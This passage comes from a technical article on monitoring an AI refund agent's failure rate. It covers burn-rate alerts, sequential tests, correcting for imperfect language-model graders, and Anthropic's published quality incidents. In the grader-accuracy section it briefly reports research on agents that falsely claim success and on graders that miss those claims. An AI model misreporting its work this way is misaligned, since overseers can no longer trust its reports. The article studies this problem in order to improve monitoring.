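The one-hour page can't fire if the target is below about 93%, as Stark also notes. Datadog considers its recommended values reasonable down to 96%, and its software refuses to create an alert with a threshold above the ceiling. Teams that write their own rules may get no warning that an alert can't fire, and it will look the same as a working alert that hasn't been triggered.

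The shop would surely want to know before the next morning that 20 customers an hour were getting wrong refunds or none, even if the lack of an alert could be defended because the objective is in no immediate danger. At a 95% target, a total outage takes 36 hours to use up the month's budget. A lenient target makes the budget large, so a lot of harm is done by the time a fixed share of it is used. For targets below 96%, Datadog advises alerting on a smaller share of the budget or over a longer window. Only the smaller share helps with the fastest page, because a longer window at the same share of the budget takes just as long to fire.

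### One or two runs in five minutes

The one-hour page also checks a five-minute window, in which the refund agent makes only one or two runs. With one run, the measured failure rate is either 0% or 100%. With two, both have to fail to meet the alert condition, because a 50% failure rate is below the threshold. If 80% of runs were failing, a window with two runs would meet the condition only 64% of the time, so the alert would keep switching off during a serious fault. If requests arrived at random instead of every three minutes, the window would be empty 19% of the time.

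The longer window has a different problem. At least 15 of 20 runs must fail to trigger the alert, because 72 per cent of 20 is 14.4. If runs fail independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least *k* of *n* fail is the binomial sum of C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for *i* from *k* to *n*, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* runs out of *n*. The next table shows this chance for one hour of the refund agent, and for one hour of a quieter agent with the same target but two runs an hour.

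| True failure rate | 20 runs an hour: at least 15 fail | 2 runs an hour: both fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Less than 1 in a trillion | 0.25% |
| 20% | About 1 in 5.5 million | 4% |
| 50% | 2% | 25% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% |

So the same rule almost never fires at 20 runs an hour and fires too easily at two. Even when half of the busier agent's refunds are wrong, the rule has only a 2% chance of sending a page in any given hour. The six-hour rule would catch that fault after about three and a half hours and 34 wrong refunds.

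The software checks the rule all month, so even a 0.25% chance of two consecutive failures adds up for the quieter agent. If runs finish every half hour and the agent fails exactly 5% of the time, two consecutive failures will page someone between three and four times a month, although nothing about the agent has changed. Irregular traffic causes more pages because a failed run with no other run in the preceding hour counts as a 100% failure rate. If requests arrive at random, the expected number is about 11 pages a month.

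Google describes the same problem at a stricter target. A service with 10 requests an hour and a 99.9% target may fail only seven times in 30 days, so a single failed request uses 13.9% of the budget and pages someone at once. (The burn rate in that hour is 100, although the workbook prints 1,000.)

### Two faults that page nobody

Suppose the refund agent normally gets 3% of runs wrong, and a new model raises this to 20%. The burn rate is then 4, below both paging thresholds. A six-hour window could still by chance reach the 36 failures needed to trigger a page, but the probability is about 0.6% per window.

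The three-day ticket opens when the three-day average reaches 5%. After *t* hours of the fault, that average is 3% + 17% × *t* ÷ 72, so the ticket opens after 8.5 hours. The 24-hour ticket opens at 15%, which would take 17 hours. Staff therefore get a ticket after about 34 wrong refunds, which is tolerable if they are at work to read it. If the fault begins at 6 pm on a Friday, the ticket opens at 2:30 am on Saturday, and someone reads it at 9 am on Monday. By then the agent has made 252 wrong refunds and used 35% of the month's budget.

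Now suppose that failures rise only from 3% to 6%. The burn rate is 1.2, and the three-day average reaches 5% after 48 hours, give or take half a day due to chance. No other rule can be expected to fire. This delay matters less, because the budget would last 25 days at that rate. Even so, the agent now fails twice as often, and its owners would probably want to know sooner.

### Remedies and what they cost

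Requiring a minimum number of failures stops one or two unlucky runs from triggering an alert. Grafana lets a team set this minimum and applies it to every window, the shortest of which is an hour. But an agent with too little traffic never reaches the minimum. If the quieter agent's owners required three failures in an hour, its one-hour page couldn't fire even in a total outage.

A longer window includes more runs. A window can also cover a fixed number of runs, such as the last 20, instead of a fixed number of hours. Detecting the same fault then takes ten times as long for the quieter agent as for the refund agent, but the fault affects no more customers in the meantime, because both alerts fire after the same number of failures.

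Pooling puts several small agents under one alert. Google recommends this for services that share a point of failure, such as a database, but warns that one member could fail completely without standing out. For example, if one of ten agents with two runs an hour each fails completely, the pooled failure rate rises from 3% to 12.7%. That increase doesn't page anyone, and it opens a ticket after about 15 hours.

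*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found the same weakness in monitoring the quality of language-model answers. When quality fell mildly on only one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop, whether an expensive grader read 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers. A monitor that tested each topic separately could detect it with the same amount of grading.

Google also suggests lowering the target for low-traffic services, but this backfires for an agent whose alert threshold is already close to a 100% error rate. With a 90% target, the refund agent's one-hour page could never fire.

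### Scheduled test tasks

A team can also create its own traffic. For the refund agent, the team could send made-up requests with known correct answers to a copy of the payment system, perhaps one every five minutes. Grafana calls synthetic traffic the ideal solution for low-traffic services. The made-up requests give a steady signal at night, and nobody has to grade the results by hand.

Google warns that test tasks can cover only a small portion of what users ask for, and that successful tests can hide real failures. If 4 of the refund agent's 20 real runs fail in an hour while all 12 test runs pass, the combined failure rate is 12.5%, although the failure rate for real runs is 20%. The owners should therefore leave test runs out of the indicator and give them their own alert.

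Testing an agent every five minutes takes 8,640 tests a month, and the cost depends heavily on the agent. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which presents a framework for testing agents after changes, gives a cost of $5 to $15 for a complex run on a frontier model. At that price, the tests would cost at least $43,000 a month. But the 7,605 trials in the paper's experiments cost $227 in total, or about three cents each. At that rate, a month of tests would cost $258.

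A cheaper kind of probe checks only whether the model behind an agent has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes sending hourly requests to 189 model endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. Each request asked for a single token (a word or part of a word), and the researchers recorded the probabilities the model gave it. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints but had no independent record to confirm them. Because such probes run continually, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) focuses on making each check cheaper. A changed model isn't necessarily worse, so the sensible response to a suspected change is to run the known-answer refund tasks straight away.

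### Sequential tests

Burn-rate rules use only the data in a recent window. A sequential test updates its evidence after every run and stops as soon as there is enough to decide. Wald's sequential probability ratio test does this for a choice between two failure rates. Bhardwaj uses it to test agents before release. Detecting a drop of ten percentage points in that setting takes about 100 trials if the number is fixed in advance. The sequential version reduced the number of trials by 78% in the paper's experiments. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes how Netflix has used sequential methods for ordinary software releases, so that a release can stop automatically when a metric gets worse.

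For a live agent the usual choice is a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which hospitals use to monitor surgeons. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the formula for outcomes that are either good or bad. The team picks a normal failure rate *p*₀ and a worse one *p*₁ that it wants to detect. After each run, it updates a score:

new score = max(0, old score + *w*)

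where *w* = ln(*p*₁ ÷ *p*₀) after a failure and ln((1 − *p*₁) ÷ (1 − *p*₀)) after a success. With 3% and 6%, a failure adds 0.693 and a success subtracts 0.031, a ratio of about 22 to 1. The refund agent's owners could simply add 22 points for each failure and subtract one for each success, never going below zero. At a 3% failure rate, the score tends to fall back towards zero. At 6%, it climbs by 0.38 points per run on average until it reaches the alarm limit.

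A higher limit reduces false alarms but slows detection. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* uses the method to monitor the rate of newborns in poor condition. For first-time mothers, with a normal rate of 0.6%, the chosen limit gave one false alarm per 1,730 births on average and took 710 births to detect a rise to 0.9%. Cumulative sums can detect problems much sooner than checking each fixed period separately. In simulations for *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative*, checking each quarter separately took 23 quarters on average to detect a problem, compared with about seven for cumulative sums and 5.5 for a moving average that gave recent results more weight.

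Anytime-valid tests give a stronger guarantee about false alarms. They treat the evidence as the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and, before each result, bets that the system has become worse. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20, however often anyone looks. This guarantee depends on a correct baseline, and a team that restarts the test every month takes the one-in-20 risk each time.

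Li shows that frequent checking can cause false alarms. The experiments monitored a language model that grades other models' answers by having it repeatedly grade a fixed set of answers with known human scores. An ordinary statistical test at the 5% level, repeated after each new grade, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for an anytime-valid test. The anytime-valid test took a median of 120 items to detect a large artificial shift in the grader and 498 to detect a real, subtle change of model version. The Page-Hinkley test, a relative of the cumulative sum, also kept false alarms low after careful calibration, but it detected the version change in only 8% of streams.

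Page-Hinkley did better on a larger change. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) studies a system that reuses stored answers for similar customer messages. For one company, the test flagged a shift in the share of correct matches at the 664th of 1,106 messages. It raised no false alarm for another company whose rate was stable. The paper calls this a prototype and doesn't establish when the shift began, so the detection delay is unknown.

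No sequential test can make up for a bad signal. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), none of the early-detection tests passed. Models became less accurate within the first 20 turns of a conversation, before any detector had a normal period to compare with. Their replies stayed coherent and grew more alike, so a monitor set to flag a drop in coherence or similarity would not have raised an alert.

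### Adjusted settings for the refund agent

The owners can choose settings based on which failures they want to catch and how many false pages they will accept. At $25 per wrong refund, a rise from 3% to 20% costs the shop an extra $85 an hour, or more than $5,000 over the weekend described above, which seems worth waking someone for. A rise to 6% costs an extra $15 an hour and can be handled with a ticket. Suppose the owners also want no more than one false page a year, even if the agent fails at exactly the tolerated rate of 5%.

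Consider a rule that fires when at least *k* of the last *n* runs have failed. It switches on when a run fails, the run that drops out of the window was a success, and exactly *k* − 1 of the *n* − 1 runs in between failed. With a failure rate of *p*, this gives:

false pages a month = 14,400 × P(exactly *k* − 1 of *n* − 1 runs fail) × *p* × (1 − *p*)

| Window | Failures needed | False pages a year at a 5% failure rate |
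|---|---|---|
| Last 20 runs (1 hour) | 7 | 1.8 |
| Last 20 runs (1 hour) | 8 | 0.2 |
| Last 120 runs (6 hours) | 17 | 1.7 |
| Last 120 runs (6 hours) | 18 | 0.5 |

The lowest thresholds that meet the owners' limit are therefore 8 of 20 and 18 of 120, which together produce 0.7 false pages a year. They correspond to burn rates of 8 and 3, or 1.1% and 2.5% of the budget, which are roughly half the shares that Google suggests.

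The 18-of-120 rule could keep firing for hours after a severe fault has ended, so it also needs a short window. Requiring at least two failures in the last 20 runs works reasonably well. That condition is met 93% of the time when a fifth of runs fail, and 12% of the time when the normal 3% fail.

For tickets, the owners can keep the three-day rule, which fires at 72 failures in the last 1,440 runs. They can drop the 24-hour rule, which never fires first, and add the cumulative score with an alarm limit of 230 points. At a steady 3% failure rate, that limit produces a false ticket about once every 13 months.

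| Fault | Standard settings | Adjusted settings |
|---|---|---|
| Every run fails | Page after 45 minutes | Page after 24 minutes |
| Failures rise from 3% to 20% | Ticket after 8.5 hours | Ticket after 3 hours, page after about 4 |
| Failures rise from 3% to 6% | Ticket after 48 hours | Ticket after about 26 hours |

These average delays assume that every run is graded correctly as soon as it ends. The cumulative score also compares the agent with its own past, not with the objective. If failures rose from 3% to 5%, it would open a ticket after about two days, even though the agent would still be meeting its target. Some teams would consider that a useful early warning and others a false alarm. The 13-month figure also depends on the baseline, because at a steady 4% failure rate the score would reach the limit about every 11 days.

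### Failures that share a cause

The calculations above treat runs as independent, but real runs often aren't. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that deployed systems produce dependent results because users adapt to earlier answers and many requests rely on the same documents and tools. A monitor should then look for a change in how likely each result is, given what came before.

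Failures that come in bursts can cause far more false alarms. Suppose the refund agent still fails 5% of the time, but in bursts of five consecutive runs, each caused by a brief fault in the order system. There would be 144 bursts a month, and about one in eight would be followed closely enough by another to put eight failures among 20 runs. The rule that should send a false page once in almost six years would send about 17 a month. The owners should replay any proposed rule on a few months of their own records before letting it page anyone. They can also treat a burst with one known cause as a single event for alerting, but still count all five failures against the budget.

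Faults at a model provider often cause many runs to fail together. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) reports that on 16 June about 10% of requests to its Opus 4.8 model failed for nearly two hours. Other Opus and Sonnet models had similar error rates for the first 37 minutes. If the refund agent made 20 calls to Opus 4.8 per run and never retried, only 12% of its runs (0.9²⁰) would have avoided a failed call. About 34 of the 39 runs in the nearly two-hour period would have failed. The standard settings would have sent a page after roughly 50 minutes, and the adjusted ones after roughly 27. One retry per call would have cut the failures to about seven runs, provided the retries failed independently.

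### Runs that last for hours

The refund agent finishes within minutes, but a coding agent may work for half a day. If each run takes six hours and the team learns the result only at the end, even a one-hour window covers only runs that began at least six hours earlier. By the time an alert fires, many more runs with the same fault are under way.

Medical statisticians face this problem because patients may die or need another operation long after treatment. *CGR-CUSUM* compared methods for monitoring implants. A chart that recorded only whether each implant had failed within a year lagged about a year behind charts that used failures as they happened. But the faster charts flagged different hospitals, and the researchers counted a few of their detections as false.

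The failure rate can mislead while runs are still in progress, because failed runs often finish sooner than successful ones. Suppose 100 coding runs start together, five crash within ten minutes, and the other 95 succeed after three hours. For most of that time, the failure rate among *finished* runs is 100%. *The STRAND Chart* describes a cautious solution, which is to count patients who haven't yet had a failure as survivors for now. To do the same for agents, a team would group runs by start time and divide the known failures by all the runs in the group. In this example, the rate reaches 5% within ten minutes and stays there.

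A team can also look for problems during a run. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies cumulative sums to signals from a single task as the agent works. When an alarm fires, the software returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint before the agent delivers an answer. This runtime check can correct the run as well as report the problem.

### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

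Anthropic has twice published an explanation of a decline in quality that its own tests had missed. Both declines are useful test cases for the alert settings, because the models kept answering but mostly gave worse answers.

According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), one bug affected "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with a larger effect from 29 August. A second bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* summarises the later technical report, which named three faults. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. The symptoms differed between platforms and models, which made the faults hard to pinpoint.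 Anthropic's internal checks missed the faults at first, and the company identified them only after many users had complained. It promised more sensitive tests and continuous monitoring.

This example uses invented percentages to reconstruct what a burn-rate alert would have done. Suppose the refund agent ran on Sonnet 4, its normal failure rate was 3%, and every run was graded correctly. From 5 August the bug affected 2% of runs, and half of those failed. From 29 August it affected 15%.

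In the first period, the failure rate would have risen to about 4%. That is within the objective, so no burn-rate rule, standard or adjusted, would have been expected to fire for 24 days. The cumulative score would have opened a ticket after about 11 days on average, though the change was so small that the wait could easily have been a week shorter or longer. From 29 August the failure rate would have been about 10%, and the three-day rule would have opened a ticket after 12 hours. Anthropic opened its public incident the following week. The standard settings would almost certainly have paged nobody. The adjusted settings would probably have sent a page within a few days, because a 10% failure rate means 12 failures in 120 runs on average, and ordinary variation would have taken some windows to 18.

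### Anthropic's faults of March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a later decline in quality to three changes in the coding agent Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's API was unaffected.

| Change | Dates | Why tests missed the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Tests showed only slightly worse results, and Anthropic accepted the loss for faster answers |
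| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce |
| An instruction to write shorter replies | 16 to 20 April | Weeks of testing with a narrower set of evaluations showed no decline |

Anthropic doesn't give the share of users or requests that each change affected. Because the changes reached different groups at different times, the overall effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and the company had trouble telling early complaints from normal variation. Human and automated code review and several kinds of test all missed the deletion bug. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* adds that staff were using different builds from the public. It also cites Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852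 session files, which found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first.

Anthropic reported a figure only for the instruction about shorter replies. During the investigation, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic immediately withdrew the instruction.

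Suppose the refund agent had used one of the affected products and the drop had raised its failure rate from 3% to 6%, as in the slower fault above. The three-day ticket would have opened on 18 April, two days before Anthropic withdrew the change, and the cumulative score would have opened a ticket on 17 April. If the agent had normally failed only 1% of the time, the same three-point increase, to 4%, would not have set off any burn-rate alert.

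The deletion bug shows how an overall failure rate can hide a high failure rate in a small share of runs. Suppose 5% of the agent's runs resumed a conversation after more than an hour, and the bug raised the failure rate of those runs to 40%. The overall failure rate would have been 4.85%, just inside the objective. There would have been one resumed run an hour, so within a day of the bug's release, a separate count of those runs would have shown about eight failures in the last 20.

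Testing before release could have caught the shorter-reply instruction without harming anyone, but it takes more runs than many teams use. A team that already knows its normal rate precisely needs about 380 test runs to detect a fall from 97% to 94% correct, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss. If it has to measure the old and new versions side by side, it needs about 820 runs of each. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually release any change that might make the model less capable.

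## How can the failure rate be measured when the grader makes mistakes?

The alert calculations so far assume that someone grades every run correctly as soon as it ends. Grading some parts of a refund takes judgement, and staff would need 480 hours a month to review every run. The owners can instead have a language model grade every run, or have people grade a sample. The model makes mistakes and the sample leaves out most runs, so either way the failure rate is an estimate.

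### Correcting the reported rate

Suppose 3% of the agent's runs truly fail. The grader catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the good runs. In a month this gives:

| | Grader flags the run | Grader passes the run |
|---|---|---|
| 432 failed runs | 346 | 86 |
| 13,968 good runs | 698 | 13,270 |

The owners see only the 1,044 flags, which are 7.25% of all runs, so the month's budget of 720 failures looks overspent by 45%, although the agent has used only 60% of it.

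The reported rate follows from the true rate and the grader's two error rates:

reported rate = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × false-flag rate

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Here that is (7.25% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 3%. The formula is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for language-model graders.

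*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect grader overstates low rates and understates high ones. The refund grader overstates the failure rate whenever fewer than 20% of runs fail. Because most of the agent's runs are good, the correction depends heavily on knowing the false-flag rate exactly.

| If the false-flag rate is really | The corrected failure rate is |
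|---|---|
| 2% | 6.7% |
| 3% | 5.5% |
| 4% | 4.3% |
| 5% | 3.0% |
| 6% | 1.7% |

If the false-flag rate were 4% instead of 5%, the month would have had 616 failures instead of 432. If the false-flag rate were below about 3.4%, the budget would be overspent after all. The catch rate matters much less. If it were 70% instead of 80%, the corrected failure rate would rise only to 3.5%.

The owners have to estimate both of the grader's error rates from runs that people have graded. If the grader flags 10 of 200 runs that people judged good, the true false-flag rate could plausibly be from 2.7% to 9.0%. The corrected failure rate could then be anything from zero to 5.8%, a range too wide to show whether the agent meets a 5% limit. Estimating the false-flag rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 runs that people judged good.

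With too few labels, the formula can give impossible rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the error rates for a film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. The correction also becomes unstable when a grader barely separates good runs from bad ones (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026), because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

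### How accurate are graders of agent runs?

Published rates of agreement between language-model graders and people vary a lot. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests phone agents on personalised tasks, a grader with a detailed rubric agreed with people on 97 of 100 runs. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a grader that filters training data for computer-using agents agreed with people in 87 of 100 cases. With only 100 labels, the 95% interval for that rate was wide, from 79.0% to 92.2%.

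Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 phone-agent runs and had two to four people judge each one. They tested six grading methods with five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. The automated graders' accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. The human judges agreed with each other 88.4% of the time before they discussed their differences.

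An agreement rate is a poor measure of a grader's accuracy when failures are rare. The refund grader is correct on about 95% of runs but still reports more than twice the true failure rate. A grader that passed every run would be correct on 97%. The owners therefore need to measure the catch rate and the false-flag rate separately.

They also can't assume that a grader errs in a particular direction. Wang and colleagues looked at the runs that at least four of five grading methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 mistakes were good runs marked as failures, often because the grader relied on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had finished earlier. With a Qwen model, 71 of the 78 mistakes were failed runs marked as successes, often because the agent had ignored a condition or done only part of the task. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) compared four graders with the majority vote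 of three people on 100 runs. Claude Sonnet passed two of the 56 failed runs, while another model passed 18% of them. In *iOSWorld* (2026), the grader was too lenient in 79 disagreements with people and too strict in 69, so neither error was much more common than the other.

Advani's results on false success are the most discouraging. When the best language-model grader flagged the most suspicious 10% of customer-service runs, it caught 13% of the false successes, while the small statistical classifier caught 72% by flagging the same share. In a second set of runs by coding agents that wrote no closing message, graders did barely better than guessing at telling false claims of success from admitted failures. They seemed to treat a long series of actions as a sign of success. The graders were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The classifier needs labelled examples from each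 new kind of task.

A grader can also notice a problem without affecting the reported failure rate. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand, using generated conversations that over-represent difficult cases. The automatic quality gate failed none of the 100 conversations in one set, although human review confirmed 23 defects in them. In 125 of a later set of 220, the language model had written a note about a suspected bug, but the notes had no effect because the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. If a gate always reports zero failures, the true failure rate can't be estimated by correcting its results.

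Human graders make mistakes too. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators independently label 80 conversations, and one found 15 defects where the other found nine. Most of the differences were real defects that one annotator had missed. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 runs that a widely used benchmark had recorded as successes and judged eight to be failures. *AlphaDiana* (2026) found that a GPT-5.6 model agreed with two annotators about the types of error in a run about as often as they agreed with each other (88.0% against 86.8%).

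False flags from human graders also inflate the measured failure rate. If the shop's staff caught every failure but wrongly marked 1% of good refunds as failures, they would measure a 3% failure rate as about 4%. A second person should therefore check the runs that the first marks as failures, at least until the owners know how often the two disagree.

### Combining machine grades with a human sample

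The simplest estimate ignores the machine. People grade *n* randomly chosen runs, and the 95% confidence interval is approximately:

failure rate ± 1.96 × √(failure rate × (1 − failure rate) ÷ *n*)

If 32 of 1,000 runs are found to be failures, the estimated failure rate is 3.2%, give or take 1.1 points. Telling a 4% failure rate from a 6% one takes about 980 runs, if the owners accept a 5% chance of mistaking 4% for 6% and a 10% chance of the reverse. At two minutes per run, that is 33 hours of work a month, or about $820 at $25 an hour.

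Machine grades on the remaining runs can add information through prediction-powered inference. This method measures the error in the machine's failure rate on the human-graded sample, then subtracts it from the machine's rate on all the other runs. Suppose the grader flagged 80 of the 1,000 sampled runs (26 of the 32 failures and 54 good runs) and 7.25% of the other 13,400. Its rate on the sample was 8.0%, which is 4.8 points above the human-graded rate of 3.2%, so the estimated failure rate is 7.25% − 4.8% = 2.45%.

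A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and makes a partial adjustment:

estimate = human rate + λ × (machine rate on other runs − machine rate on the sample)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and with λ = 0 it ignores the machine grades. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the best value of λ. When there are many machine grades, it is close to the failure rate among flagged runs minus the failure rate among passed runs. Here λ is about 0.3, because only a third of flagged runs really failed.

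| Method, using the same 1,000 human grades | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades alone | 3.2% | ±1.1 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 2.2% | ±2.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.45% | ±1.6 points |
| PPI++ | 3.0% | ±1.0 points |

All four intervals stay below 5%, so the owners can be fairly confident that the agent is within its budget. But two of the methods are less precise than ignoring the machine grades. Lee and colleagues found the same for the Rogan–Gladen correction with all seven graders they tested on comparisons between chatbots. On similar data, Chen and colleagues found that PPI++ intervals were about a third as wide as Rogan–Gladen ones.

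PPI++ gives the refund agent's owners as much precision as grading another 290 runs by hand. To tell a 4% failure rate from a 6% one, they need to grade about 670 runs instead of 980. With a better grader that caught 95% of failures and wrongly flagged only 1% of good runs, they would need about two-thirds fewer human grades than with no grader.

They can also choose which runs people grade. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, recommend grading more of the runs whose result is uncertain, as long as every run has a known chance of selection. For example, staff could grade 314 of the 1,044 flagged runs and 686 of the 13,356 passed ones. If they found 104 failures in the flagged sample and 4 in the passed sample, the estimate would be about 346 failures among all flagged runs and 78 among all passed runs, or a failure rate of 2.9%. The margin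 shrinks to about 0.7 points for the same amount of work, but that figure is rough because it depends on only four missed failures.

### Reusing old labels

Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference gives wrong estimates if owners measure the grader's errors once and keep using the result after the agent's failure rate changes. Owners will be tempted to do this because human grading is expensive. Suppose that in June 3% of runs failed, and the owners found that the grader's rate was 4.25 points too high. In July 8% of runs fail, and the grader marks 11% as failures. Subtracting June's 4.25 points gives 6.75%, which is too low. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the correct rate of 8% because it uses the grader's error rates on good and bad runs separately.

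But those error rates may depend on the kind of run. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis in which three graders of web agents wrongly marked 12–16% of the shortest third of successful runs as failures, and 52–82% of the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not repeat that analysis and don't claim that length itself caused the errors. In their own, partly simulated comparison of four agents, reusing one pair of error rates for all of them gave estimates that were off by up to 24.5 points. Those estimates never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts, while fresh random audits kept the average error below 0.3 points.

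The refund agent could have this problem even if neither the agent nor the grader changes. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 3% of good short conversations and 13% of good long ones, and a fifth of conversations are long, so the overall false-flag rate is 5%. If a product recall doubles the share of long conversations, that rate rises to 7%. The old correction, which assumes the 5% rate, would give a failure rate of 5.6% when the true rate was still 3%. Checking a small random sample of conversations every month avoids the problem.

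Frequent checking makes confidence intervals less reliable, as it does alerts, so the owners should also decide in advance when to look at the result. Ameur and colleagues simulated audits that recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every run, up to 3,000 runs. The interval contained the true rate at every look in only 53.5% of the audits. An anytime-valid interval did so in 99.5% but was wider.

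### When the grader changes

A new version of the grader can change the reported failure rate even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the owners switch to a model that wrongly flags 8% of good refunds instead of 5%. The reported rate rises from 7.25% to 10.2%. Applying the correction for the old grader then gives an estimated failure rate of 6.9%, well over the budget.

Newer graders aren't reliably stricter. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient, by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma model showed no clear shift on the main set. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote specific comments about each one. The same Mistral model could still tell good from bad when it reviewed code, and research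 proposals are quite different from agent runs, so a grader needs testing on the task it will grade.

Zhang and Yang suggest making about 200 test calls before switching graders. If the new grader's scores have all shifted in one direction, the owners can recalibrate them. If it ranks the items differently, they have to grade the old items again. If it gives nearly everything the same score, they shouldn't use it.

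A provider may also change a model without telling anyone. Li's fixed set of human-graded answers can reveal this. The product can't affect old answers, so if their scores move, the grader has changed. When the alarms on the fixed set and on live traffic go off at about the same time, Li's rule is to attribute the change to the grader. The rule correctly identified a change of model version in all 60 test runs, and a stricter grading prompt in 110 of 120. It works only if the grader rescores the fixed set often enough for that alarm to go off in time; otherwise the team will blame the product. For the refund agent, the set would need many failed runs as well as good ones, and new examples whenever the shop changes its policy.

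### A fast rate for alerts and a slow rate for decisions

Machine grades arrive within minutes and human grades take days or weeks, so they can serve different purposes. *Agent SLOs Without Ground Truth*, a practitioner's essay on tianpan.co that presents no data, proposes two budgets. The fast one is for alerts and uses signals such as repeated requests and handovers to staff, while the slower one is for reviews and uses graded runs. For the refund agent, the owners can use the machine-graded failure rate to trigger alerts and the human-audited rate to judge whether the agent has met its objective.

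The alert thresholds have to allow for the grader's mistakes. At a true failure rate of 5%, the grader flags 8.75% of runs, so the three-day ticket should open at 126 flags in 1,440 runs instead of 72, or it would be open all the time. Paging at 8 flags in 20 runs would cause about nine false pages a year, compared with one in almost six years with perfect grades. Raising the threshold to 10 flags in 20 runs makes false pages rare again, but if every run failed, the page would take about 38 minutes instead of 24. The cumulative score would take about three days to detect a rise in the failure rate from 3% to 6%, compared with about 26 hours with perfect grades.

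The slow rate, measured from a weekly sample of 230 runs, has a margin of error of nearly three percentage points at a 5% failure rate, so the owners need about a month of samples to tell 4% from 6%. Staff may also copy the machine's mistakes if they can see its verdict, so the grading form should hide the verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges this risk in its own labelling.

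If the fast rate rises but the audit finds nothing wrong, tianpan.co advises finding out why before changing the threshold, since customers may have started asking harder questions. It is more dangerous if the fast rate stays normal while the audited rate gets worse, because the alert no longer warns anyone. The owners should then act on the audit and repair the alert. If the audit is late, the dashboard should show the result as unknown.

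Neither rate is much use for rare, serious failures. If the agent sends five of a month's 14,400 refunds to the wrong person, a random sample of 1,000 has a 70% chance of containing none of them. Even if the grader flagged all five, those flags would be hard to notice among its 700 or so false ones. A program that compares every refund with the card the customer paid with would find all five.

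## How does a tolerated failure rate set the strictness of a check?

Once the refund agent's owners can measure how often it fails, they can use the error budget to decide how strict a runtime check should be. Most checks score how likely a run is to be wrong and stop every run that scores at or above a threshold. The score can come from a language model, a statistical classifier or a count of broken rules. Lowering the threshold makes the check stricter.

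Suppose 8% of the agent's 14,400 monthly runs, or 1,152, would fail without a check. The budget allows 720 failures, so the check has to catch at least 432, or 37.5% of the runs that would fail. The owners try three thresholds on a risk score from 0 to 100.

| Stop runs that score | Failures caught | Good runs stopped | Escaped failures a month | False stops a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 40% | 1% | 691 | 132 |
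| 60 or more | 60% | 3% | 461 | 397 |
| 30 or more | 90% | 15% | 115 | 1,987 |

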